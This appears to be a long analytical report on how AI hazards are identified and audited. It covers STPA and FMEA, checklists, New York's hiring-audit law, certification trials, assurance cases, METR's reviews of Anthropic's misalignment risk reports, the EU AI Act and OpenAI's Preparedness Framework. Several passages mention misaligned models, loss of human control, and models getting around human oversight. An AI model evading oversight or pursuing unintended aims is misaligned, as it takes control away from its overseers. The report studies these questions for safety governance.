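A method that works well in a study won't help a company whose developers can't or won't use it. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about their first impressions of FMEA and STPA. The interviewees liked the structure of both methods but doubted that their companies had the skills or incentives to use them. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Others asked how the methods would work for a model with many possible uses.

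One researcher said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire AI system. This is a serious obstacle to STPA, which requires such a model before analysts can examine any commands. Many interviewees already knew processes like FMEA but were less familiar with STPA, and they wanted concrete evidence that it worked before trying it. Most interviews lasted about an hour, so they can indicate whether the methods appeal to people but not how many hazards a trained team would find.

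Checklists fit more easily into existing work. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They concluded that such a list could formalize improvised efforts and strengthen the position of individual employees who argue for fairness. An engineer who suspects that hiring data is biased could point to the relevant row and ask for a week to investigate. A checklist can therefore lead a company to deal with more hazards even if the engineer learns nothing new from it.

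Madaio and colleagues warn that developers may misuse a checklist that doesn't reflect their needs. General-purpose resources can also lack the relevance or detail practitioners need to use them, so a follow-up paper, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, looks at how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own work.

### Why surgical checklists are a poor comparison

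A surgical checklist mainly reminds a team to carry out steps that everyone already accepts, such as confirming the patient's identity before the first cut. If patients do better afterwards, that is evidence that skilled people forget familiar steps and that a list helps them remember. People who favour checklists sometimes cite this success, but it is hardly evidence that a list helps people discover hazards nobody has written down.

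Hospitals use other methods to find hazards. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of research on surgery, describes teams that used FMEA and found problems such as understaffing and poor communication, and a SWIFT study that identified 102 risks.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, make a similar distinction for companies trying to build AI as capable as people. They recommend checklists for routine decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, but not for identifying risks. To identify risks, they strongly recommend taxonomies, alongside other techniques, so lists still have an important role in their advice.

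The surgical evidence is more relevant to the parts of AI development that consist of known steps. Developers know they should keep the final test data out of training, but someone working to a deadline may forget to check. A row on a form could prevent that mistake for much the same reason that it helps in surgery.

### Knowing which entries matter

A list can include the right hazard and still fail to help if the developer doesn't realise that the hazard matters for their system. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that occasionally summarises a document wrongly. The risk may be low if someone wants the gist of a film review and high if the document is a legal contract. The model is equally unreliable in both cases, and a taxonomy would have the same entry for both.

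Taxonomies range from ten entries to thousands, and a developer can't examine every entry of the longer ones in depth. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM propose identifying risks separately for the model, its data, the prompt, the use and the surrounding circumstances. The intended use determines which risks matter. A company could reuse what it knows about a model's tendency to invent facts, but would have to reconsider how serious that is for each new product. In the hiring example, hidden instructions matter because applicants write the text that the system reads, and they would matter much less if trusted staff wrote all of it.

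The proposal also assigns each risk to a stage of development and to the people who know enough to assess it. This could help because the person filling in the form often wasn't there when someone else chose the data. But it is an early design, illustrated with a few risks, and it isn't yet evidence that developers would choose the right risks.

Other tools prompt developers while they work. Piorkowski and colleagues mention a system that Wang and colleagues built and tested to help people notice possible risks as they write prompts for a prototype. They also cite Herdel and colleagues, who discuss using language models to imagine an AI system's uses and risks. An example of harm from a similar product could make an abstract entry such as "unfair treatment" easier to apply, but it could also narrow the developer's attention to that example. Piorkowski and colleagues judge that none of the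 aids they reviewed produces a set of risks that fully reflects a particular use.

### What a team can afford

The clinic's workshops give a rough idea of how long each method takes. With five participants and two facilitators, SWIFT took 14 person-hours and FMEA took about 38, excluding lunch. SWIFT found 4.4 risks per person-hour and FMEA found 1.9, although the FMEA group also rated its risks and decided which to pursue. Both groups saved time because somebody had already described the service's tasks for an earlier study.

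For the image generator, the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of six analyses, or 60 to 72 hours in all. Before that, the team held three workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight industry experts. Larger efforts can still be worthwhile. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers spent five months part-time using STPA to study a service's reliability. Google estimated that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

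A small team may do better with a good list than with a poor analysis. Suppose two developers have one working day to look for hazards in the CV-screening system, and neither has used STPA before. They might spend most of the day drawing the control diagram, and if they left the recruiter out of it, they would miss every hazard that involves her. They would probably do better to start with a two-hour what-if discussion with the recruiter, before a list narrows everyone's attention. They could then spend the other six hours on the 24 hazards in the Siemens list, at 15 minutes each.

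A company whose AI agent can change important software has more to lose and can usually afford more analysis. It could pay for an experienced STPA analyst and a separate FMEA or what-if group, then use the overlap between their results to decide whether to keep looking for hazards.

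## Which approach lets auditors reach reliable judgments?

An auditor's judgment is reliable if it is right and a second auditor with the same evidence would reach it. Fixed lists and metrics make it easier for auditors to agree, but goals and assurance cases give them a better chance of noticing that the agreed answer is wrong. No published study appears to have compared the verdicts of separate teams using each approach to audit the same AI system, so the evidence comes from individual trials and one city's law.

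| Test | Fixed list or metric | Goals and an assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Would two auditors agree? | Usually on the calculation, less often on what it applies to | On test results, less often on whether the argument is good enough |
| Can a developer game it? | By improving the listed number or avoiding the audit | By choosing easy goals and favourable evidence |
| What does it cost? | Little, once the data exist | A lot of skilled time, and access to the developer's records and staff |
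| Can it find something nobody listed? | Only if the auditor goes beyond the form | Yes, if the auditor looks for it |

### Measuring agreement

Counting how often two auditors agree can make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose they each assess the same 100 items and each marks 90 as adequate and ten as inadequate. They agree on 84 items, which sounds good. But only two of the ten items that one auditor marked as inadequate are among the other's ten. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

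kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked a random 90% of the items as adequate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Audit methods for AI rarely come with such a figure. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that combines interviews with a grid of best practices. For each topic, an outside assessor grades both the team's process and its results on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". On one topic, a system is rated basic if it fits "some" existing best practices and intermediate if it fits "most". Two assessors could easily disagree about which of these applies.

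The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems, one that tagged business documents and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They did not report whether two assessors would give the same system the same grades. The only agreement they reported was between two researchers who labelled the themes in three interview transcripts. Of the six outside experts they consulted, three thought errors could arise from inconsistent judgments, among other causes, and two didn't consider the process prone to error.

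The prototype's lowest overall grade is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so an assessor who can't see enough can give that grade instead of guessing. This would help auditors avoid false agreement.

### New York's fixed metric

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known attempt to have every auditor of hiring software do the same calculation. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion have needed an independent bias audit of the tool from the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

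The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

The auditor has to do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An example with 100 applicants in each group shows that the combinations matter.

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 30 of 100 | 30% | 0.60 |
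| Black men | 50 of 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 50 of 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 30 of 100 | 30% | 0.60 |

Men and women both have a selection rate of 40%, and so do Black and white applicants. An auditor who checked sex and race separately would find ratios of 1.00 throughout and miss the problem. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

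Two competent auditors with the same data should get the same ratios. But the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to fix a low one. Many people compare the ratios with 0.8, a figure from 1978 federal guidelines. The ratios also don't cover age or disability, so they would not reveal that the hiring system rejects people who were out of work through illness.

An auditor also can't tell from a ratio what caused it. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that could help with job-matching software that interviews candidates. The auditor swaps the gendered words in an interview transcript and checks whether the software extracts different skills. The researchers haven't yet reported results from this test, but an auditor could use it alongside the ratio.

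### Compliance and enforcement in New York

Employers could most easily avoid a bad result by deciding that the law didn't apply. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. A company whose recruiter looks at each recommendation can argue that its tool isn't covered, even if she nearly always accepts the recommendation.

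For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because some used no such tool and others might have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Employers with poor ratios have more reason to decide this, so the published audits may give too favourable a picture.

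The fixed formula did not settle how to audit either. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and concluded that it did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers had to work this out for themselves.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller allows a rare direct comparison of two sets of reviewers. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The question was whether the companies had complied with the law, which is much simpler than whether an AI system is safe. The Comptroller also found that the department relied on complaints but had received very few, and that three quarters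 of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

Fixed metrics may still be useful despite New York's problems. A law would be harder to avoid if it had a clear scope, required every user of hiring software to publish the same ratios, and provided for regular inspections. But those ratios would still measure only one harm.

### Trying to certify an emotion recognition system

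The Fraunhofer catalogue requires much more of an auditor. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tested it by trying to certify a system they hadn't built. They chose RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records a viewer's face and a film changes according to the emotion the software detects. The software was EmoPy, an open-source program with public documentation.

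The researchers described the system and rated its need for protection in each dimension, as the catalogue requires. The need was medium for fairness, reliability, data protection, and autonomy and control, and low for transparency and security. They then examined only reliability and fairness, which they judged enough to learn how the procedure works.

The system failed on both reliability and fairness. On reliability, the auditors found that it performed well enough for its purpose but lacked robustness tests and complete documentation. They thought it could be certified if somebody supplied these. On fairness, nobody had defined which groups to compare or how, and nobody had analyzed possible bias in enough depth. The auditors judged that fixing this would take significant further work.

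The artist's team had not disclosed which trained model the installation used or which emotions it recognised. The researchers assumed that the model was EmoPy's standard network, with anger, fear, calm and surprise as its four categories. If they were wrong, they had assessed a different system from the one in the gallery.

EmoPy also no longer had a development team. Its former lead developer answered questions, but had forgotten some details and had no reason to run new tests. In a normal audit, the developer would fill a gap by writing the missing document or improving the model. Here a gap could only count against the system, so the researchers had to choose between "certifiable" and "not certifiable".

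They nevertheless found the catalogue effective. Its detail made them less likely to overlook something important, and they particularly valued the opening overview of the system and the distinction between the model and the software around it. But it was slow to work through, partly because some questions were nearly the same, and it gave little guidance on how to answer them. Autischer and colleagues don't report how many hours they spent, so a company can't use the trial to estimate the cost.

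A bigger concern is that the catalogue directed auditors only to documents, not to the code. This helps a company that wants to keep its code secret, but it also means that an auditor may end up assessing how well the developer writes documentation. The catalogue does allow independent tests, and the researchers ran some in their next study.

### What testing added

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), the same researchers rebuilt the emotion recogniser so that they could change it. Their first version, meant to behave like the original, classified about 54% of faces correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions.

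Testing revealed something that the accuracy figure had hidden. The model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%. The researchers also measured entropy, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

The maximum entropy for four answers is ln 4, or about 1.386, when each has a probability of 25%. The model's entropy was 1.38, so it gave all four emotions almost the same probability, even when its first choice was correct.

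The researchers then built a larger network, added more varied images, and labelled the faces by sex, race and age group so they could compare results. The new model reached 68.2% accuracy, above their minimum of 60%, and its average confidence rose to 78.7%. They concluded that the system now met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

The study is good evidence that an audit can improve a system when the auditor can test it and somebody can act on the results. It is weaker evidence that the final verdict was right:

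- The researchers built the improved system, set its targets and judged whether it had passed. They don't explain why 60% is enough.
- Confidence of 78.7% is about ten points higher than the model's accuracy, so the new model is overconfident on average. The old one was underconfident. A rise in confidence is not an improvement in itself.
- Accuracy for people aged 70 or over was only 45.6%, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers couldn't find more training images and said older people were not the installation's main audience. They still described the differences between groups as acceptable in every category they tested.
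- The two versions used different sets of images, so the rise in accuracy from 54% to 68% isn't a clean comparison.

The low confidence may also be specific to the rebuilt version, because the 2025 paper lists 15,640 adjustable parameters for EmoPy's network, while the rebuilt version had about 1,700.

Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that this was a self-certification and that independent certification would provide additional validation. An outside auditor might have accepted the result for an art installation, but would probably have asked them to record the failure for older people as a missed criterion.

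### How an auditor examines an assurance case

A goal-based assessment ends with an assurance case, which the auditor has to know how to analyze. The case consists of a claim about the system, the evidence the developer measured or recorded, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones.

In the hiring example, the main claim might be that next year the system will treat qualified women and men equally, within the agreed limit. Three smaller claims could support it: the difference in rejection rates was below two points in the test, the recruiters judged correctly who was qualified, and next year's applicants will resemble those in the test. The auditor checks the evidence for each one, then asks whether all three could be true and the main claim still false. This could happen if the company changed the software after the test, so the developer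 has to add a fourth claim, that the version in use is the one it tested.

Doubts add up in an argument like this. If an auditor is 95% sure of each of the four claims and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With ten such claims it is about 60%. An auditor who approves each page of a long case may therefore have less reason to trust its conclusion than it seems. More claims can instead strengthen the case when each is a separate reason for the same conclusion, because the others still support it if one fails. The auditor needs to know which kind of argument the developer is making.

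### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases because their authors set out to show that a system is safe. People who want to support a conclusion tend to notice evidence for it and explain away the rest. She argued in 2011 that engineers should instead start by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

The most cited example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft's recently completed safety case should have identified this danger. An independent review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had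 flown for more than 30 years. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when it presented the work as finished.

The firm QinetiQ was supposed to act as independent adviser, but it endorsed the work without a proper basis. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and to call them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong.

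One accident can't establish how often confirmation bias undermines a safety case, and someone filling in a checklist may also have already decided the answer. But the criticism applies especially to assurance cases because the developer chooses what to argue and which evidence to present.

### Looking for reasons the argument might fail

The usual reply is that authors and auditors should search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, distinguish three kinds, which would look like this in the hiring case:

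- **A reason to think the claim is false.** Qualified women who apply for part-time jobs are rejected far more often than men.
- **A reason to distrust the evidence.** The recruiters who judged the test applicants could see their names, and so could usually guess their sex.
- **A reason why good evidence might not support the claim.** The company is about to start hiring nurses, and all the test applicants wanted office jobs.

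For each defeater, the developer has to show that it doesn't apply, change the system, or admit that a doubt remains. Besides checking references, the auditor can then write her own defeaters before reading the developer's and see which ones the developer missed.

Goodenough and colleagues suggest expressing confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, such as eight out of ten. This figure helps track the remaining work, but it is a poor measure of safety. A developer can raise it by adding and then eliminating trivial defeaters, and the two that remain may be the serious ones. It also leaves out any defeater that nobody has identified, but an auditor who thinks of one can add it without waiting for someone to revise a standard form.

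### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which are models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The argument has eight numbered claims, some with subclaims, followed by a list of limitations, so a reader can see what the conclusion depends on and object to a particular step.

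METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

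Anthropic and METR reach the same verdict for different reasons, so an audit that recorded only the verdict would miss a difference that matters for later models. If good safeguards keep the risk low, the conclusion might hold for a stronger model with the same safeguards. If the conclusion depends on what the models can't yet do, every more capable model needs a new argument. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

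The seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is about whether the list of dangers is complete, since the rest of the case covers only the dangers that Anthropic thought of. It takes up about two pages of the report, while the claim about unknown, severe misalignment takes up about twelve. The shorter section isn't necessarily worse, but an auditor looking for a danger nobody listed would have good reason to start with the seventh claim.

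The wording of the claims makes them hard to test. Several use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" or "likely to be mitigated", and two reviewers could accept the same evidence but disagree about whether it justifies "somewhat". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic's numbered claims make its reasoning easier to follow, but they are still hard to verify.

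Access also limits what a reviewer can conclude. The October review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

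METR had much more non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). This time Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company and its reviewer can therefore disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold, even one the company set itself.

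METR had been more critical of the same part of Anthropic's previous report. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it found that the February report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. METR (2026) then published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In the first Graz trial, nobody could respond to the auditors' findings in this way. These reviews all come from METR, though, so they don't show whether another organisation would have reached the same judgments.

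### Searching for failures without a fixed list

An auditor who wants to find unlisted failures has to follow up on surprises, but if she keeps testing different groups until one looks bad, one eventually will by chance. The hospital avoided a similar problem by fixing the number of letters in advance, but an auditor can't plan a search for something she hasn't thought of.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses this problem. It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that is large enough to matter and on which the system's average score falls below a target:

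share of inputs in the group ≥ ε, and average score in the group < g

"Anytime-valid" means that the statistical guarantee still holds if the auditor looks at the results after every test and decides whether to continue.

One standard way to do this is to keep a running score. Suppose the hiring system must read the work history correctly in at least 95% of CVs. The auditor notices a mistake in a CV with a long career break, so she draws new CVs with such breaks at random. She starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 4 whenever the system misreads a CV and by 0.842 whenever it reads one correctly. If the system meets the target, these numbers keep the score from rising on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many CVs she checks. Three mistakes in nine CVs give 4³ × 0.842⁶, or about 23, so she can stop and report a failure.

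She can also carry her score over to another group, such as people with foreign qualifications, as long as she chooses the group before seeing the new results. A score of 20 would then be evidence that the system misses the target in at least one of the groups she tested.

The method has limits that matter for rare or unexpected harms. It ignores groups smaller than ε, and someone has to know the correct answer for each test. The auditor still has to think of career breaks or notice the first mistake.

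### Paying for a better judgment

The impact ratio takes minutes to calculate once an employer has the data. An assurance review needs people who can question the developer's reasoning, and developers who are willing to answer. Kim and colleagues interviewed four people about the document-tagging tool and seven about the housing system, for one to two hours each, which comes to 11 to 22 hours before any analysis. They didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation in these trials, so a full assessment would take longer.

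The interviews did uncover problems that a test of the model would have missed. The company had built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and it had not properly consulted the intended users. One of the tool's designers said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never deployed it. An assessor who had spoken to the users at the start might have saved the company most of the cost.

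Few companies may volunteer for this. One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment, since internal teams know the business and the system better. The people Kim and colleagues interviewed suggested keeping the full process for high-risk systems, asking people fewer questions about stages they don't know well, and replacing some interviews with emails. These changes would reduce the work involved, but emails would also give the developer more time to prepare favourable answers.

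## Do laws and standards use lists, goals or both?

Companies may rarely volunteer for a demanding outside assessment, so laws and standards largely determine how much assessment happens. The main ones for AI combine lists and goals. They name some hazards that every developer must address, require the developer to look for others, and usually let the developer set the thresholds.

### What the EU AI Act names and what it leaves open

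The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives recruitment, emotion recognition and credit scoring as examples, so the CV-screening system would be covered. The paint inspection system probably wouldn't be, because a missed scratch doesn't endanger anyone.

Schnitzer and colleagues split the requirements, which are in Articles 9 to 15, into 87 separate duties to derive their 2026 list of risk sources. They made a new entry for each numbered point and for each "shall", "must" or "may". This gave 111 candidates, and they dropped 24 that impose no separate duty on a company. The table shows how they classified the rest.

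| Article | AI-specific risk sources | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10. Data | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11. Technical documentation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12. Record-keeping | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13. Information for the system's users | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14. Human oversight | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 40 | 20 |

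The article on risk management doesn't name any AI-specific risk sources. It requires the provider to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This is essentially a goal-based assessment in which the provider finds the hazards and chooses the limits. Schnitzer and colleagues think the legislators did this deliberately. EU product law often puts general requirements in legislation and technical details in standards, which are easier to update.

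Articles 10, 13, 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act are closer to a hazard list. For example, Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Each condition implies a hazard. Of the 40 risk sources that Schnitzer and colleagues derived, 17 concern data, 13 concern how people and the system interact, and 10 are technical failures or attacks.

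Several of the hiring company's problems are among them. Its lopsided record of past hires comes under "insufficiently representative data", and a recruiter who accepts every recommendation comes under "automation bias". Retraining the system on people it had helped to select would be "self-reinforcing bias through feedback loops".

The company would still have to choose its own limits, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify that level for a CV screener. The article is more specific about attacks such as data poisoning than about accuracy or robustness.

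The list of 40 also has gaps. Schnitzer and colleagues say that the requirements don't explicitly address changes in the data after training, model explainability, or emergent behaviour, meaning abilities or tendencies that developers didn't plan. The omission of explainability is debatable, because their own list includes output that people can't interpret. The omission of emergent behaviour is more serious for AI agents, because this list, like the one from 2023, has hardly anything about an AI system that attacks someone else's system.

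This is why Schnitzer and colleagues call the list a minimum. A provider that dealt with all 40 entries would still have to search for other foreseeable risks under Article 9. The list also leaves out risks that appear only in other parts of the Act, such as its prohibited practices.

The figure of 27 depends on how strictly one reads the law. At least one of the four raters saw an AI-specific risk source in 44 of the 87 requirements, so a looser reading would raise the share from 31% to about half. Agreement on this category was respectable but far from perfect (kappa 0.61). The number of requirements is also a poor measure of the work involved, because giving the provider's contact details and making the system accurate enough each count as one requirement.

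An auditor can check many of the 60 process and documentation duties from records, but these checks, like a completed checklist, don't show that the company found the important hazards. Often there won't be an outside auditor, because the Act lets providers of hiring software assess their own compliance.

### Deadlines without a finished standard

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as CV screeners, but the EU postponed them with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the law was published on 24 July and took effect three days later.

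The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI systems inside regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission had wanted to link the start date to the availability of standards, but Paul, Weiss note that the final law has fixed dates. The duties will therefore apply even if the standards are late.

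Companies care about the standards because a provider that follows an officially recognised one can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For risk management, the relevant draft is CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228, which gives examples of hazards and leaves risk levels to the provider. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* summarises the process, in which a provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. The process continues throughout the system's life.

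CEN-CENELEC submitted the draft to its national members for comment in May 2026. In Germany, DIN published a German and English version on 11 September and accepted comments until 11 November.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary procedure that may make the next step for AI standards quicker than usual. If the response to a draft is positive, the two bodies can publish it without a final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. The first edition could therefore contain a flaw that somebody has already pointed out, but that may be a reasonable trade-off for giving companies a standard to work with before December 2027.

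Even a finished standard won't specify how large a difference between men and women is acceptable in the hiring company's system. Criteria for acceptable risk are harder to set for fundamental rights than for injuries. A machine builder can estimate the number of crushed hands per year and compare it with the figure for similar machines, but there is no such record of people who unfairly lost the chance of an interview. Two companies could follow every step of the standard, and one might still defend a limit of one percentage point and the other a limit of five.

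### Named risks and an open search in the EU code

The high-risk rules suit systems with a known use. Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models cover "systemic" risks, which are harms large enough to affect the public or society as a whole. A voluntary EU code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can comply.

The code names four risks that every participating company must assess:

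- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The company also has to look for risks that aren't already named. It starts from broad types of harm, including harm to public health, public security and fundamental rights, and lists what its model might cause. It then decides which of those risks are systemic. For each systemic risk, named or newly identified, it has to set criteria for acceptable risk and show that the model meets them.

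The fixed part prevents a company from ignoring cyberattacks because its own analysis found no cause for concern. It also lets a regulator compare how different companies handle the same danger. The open part is necessary because the four named risks could soon be out of date, but it is easier to neglect. A company could list an inconvenient risk and then conclude that it isn't systemic, and the EU's AI Office would have to notice and object.

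OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and a California law on frontier AI. The announcement names the code's four risks as examples of what the framework covers, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI's own search found any others.

According to the full document, OpenAI applies the process to its released models, and to models in internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. Anthropic's incidents are a good reason to include internal use.

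### UL 4600 and its prompts

UL 4600 is a standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL. It requires the developer to write a safety case for the whole product but lets the developer choose the technology and tests. It also contains long lists of prompts about what the case should cover, from bad weather and unusual road users to maintenance and software updates.

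Some prompts are mandatory, some are only recommendations, and the developer can skip others by explaining why they don't apply. To satisfy a prompt, the developer has to show where the safety case deals with the matter and what the evidence is. For example, if the prompt concerns unusual road users, an assessor can ask whether the developer thought of e-scooters and whether the test data contained any.

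Because developers are expected to miss something, the standard requires them to keep collecting data after the product goes into use and compare it with the claims in the safety case. Suppose one claim is that a car always leaves cyclists at least one metre of space. If a car passes a cyclist at 60 centimetres, the claim is false even if nobody is hurt. The developer has to find out why it happened and then change the car, the argument or the conditions in which the car may drive. If the cause is a type of vehicle that wasn't on anyone's list, the developer can add it before there is a collision.

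Of the approaches in these documents, this feedback best addresses the problem of incomplete lists, but it depends on the developer being able to detect near misses. A car can record its distance from a cyclist, but the hiring company would have to collect comparable evidence, for example by having recruiters interview a random sample of the people the system rejected.

### OpenAI's short list of severe risks

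AI companies also write their own rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main set, the Preparedness Framework, begins with a short list of dangerous capabilities. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared that version with the 24 subdomains in MIT's repository, which Saeri helped to build.

OpenAI's framework prioritises three areas for testing: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To be chosen, a risk had to meet five criteria by being plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

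Coggins and colleagues found that the framework calls for OpenAI to test for some of the risks in only three of the 24 subdomains. It calls for research, but not systematic testing, in another three. In the other 18, OpenAI is free to evaluate risks, but the framework doesn't call for it. Even the three priority subdomains are only partly covered. In the one that includes weapons, the framework calls for research on nuclear and radiological weapons but doesn't mention autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

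OpenAI would probably reply that it never meant the framework to be its only safety document. It calls the framework one part of a "safety stack", and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for many other problems, including bias, invented facts and deception. Using the same emergency procedure for a biased CV screener and a biological weapon would also be odd.

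That reply is mostly fair. The figure of 21 out of 24 shows only how narrow one document is, so it can't be used to count the risks that OpenAI ignores. But the framework has no thresholds or specific safeguards for the risks it doesn't prioritise. For example, OpenAI may test for bias, but the framework sets no level of bias that would block a model's release.

The criterion that a risk must be measurable is harder to defend. It makes sense for setting thresholds, since nobody can apply a threshold to something they can't measure. But using it to choose which dangers deserve attention could exclude a serious one only because the tests for it don't exist yet. Coggins and colleagues similarly say that a capability can cause severe harm without being measurable, new or sudden.

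### Who can overrule the framework

For the risks on its list, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more like a goal-based assessment. It has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports, one on what a model can do and one on its safeguards and the evidence that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model.

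The leaders can reject the advisory group's advice, and the chief executive can decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Coggins and colleagues classify each rule by how strongly it binds the people it applies to, and conclude that the framework "requests" some precautions but "demands" none.

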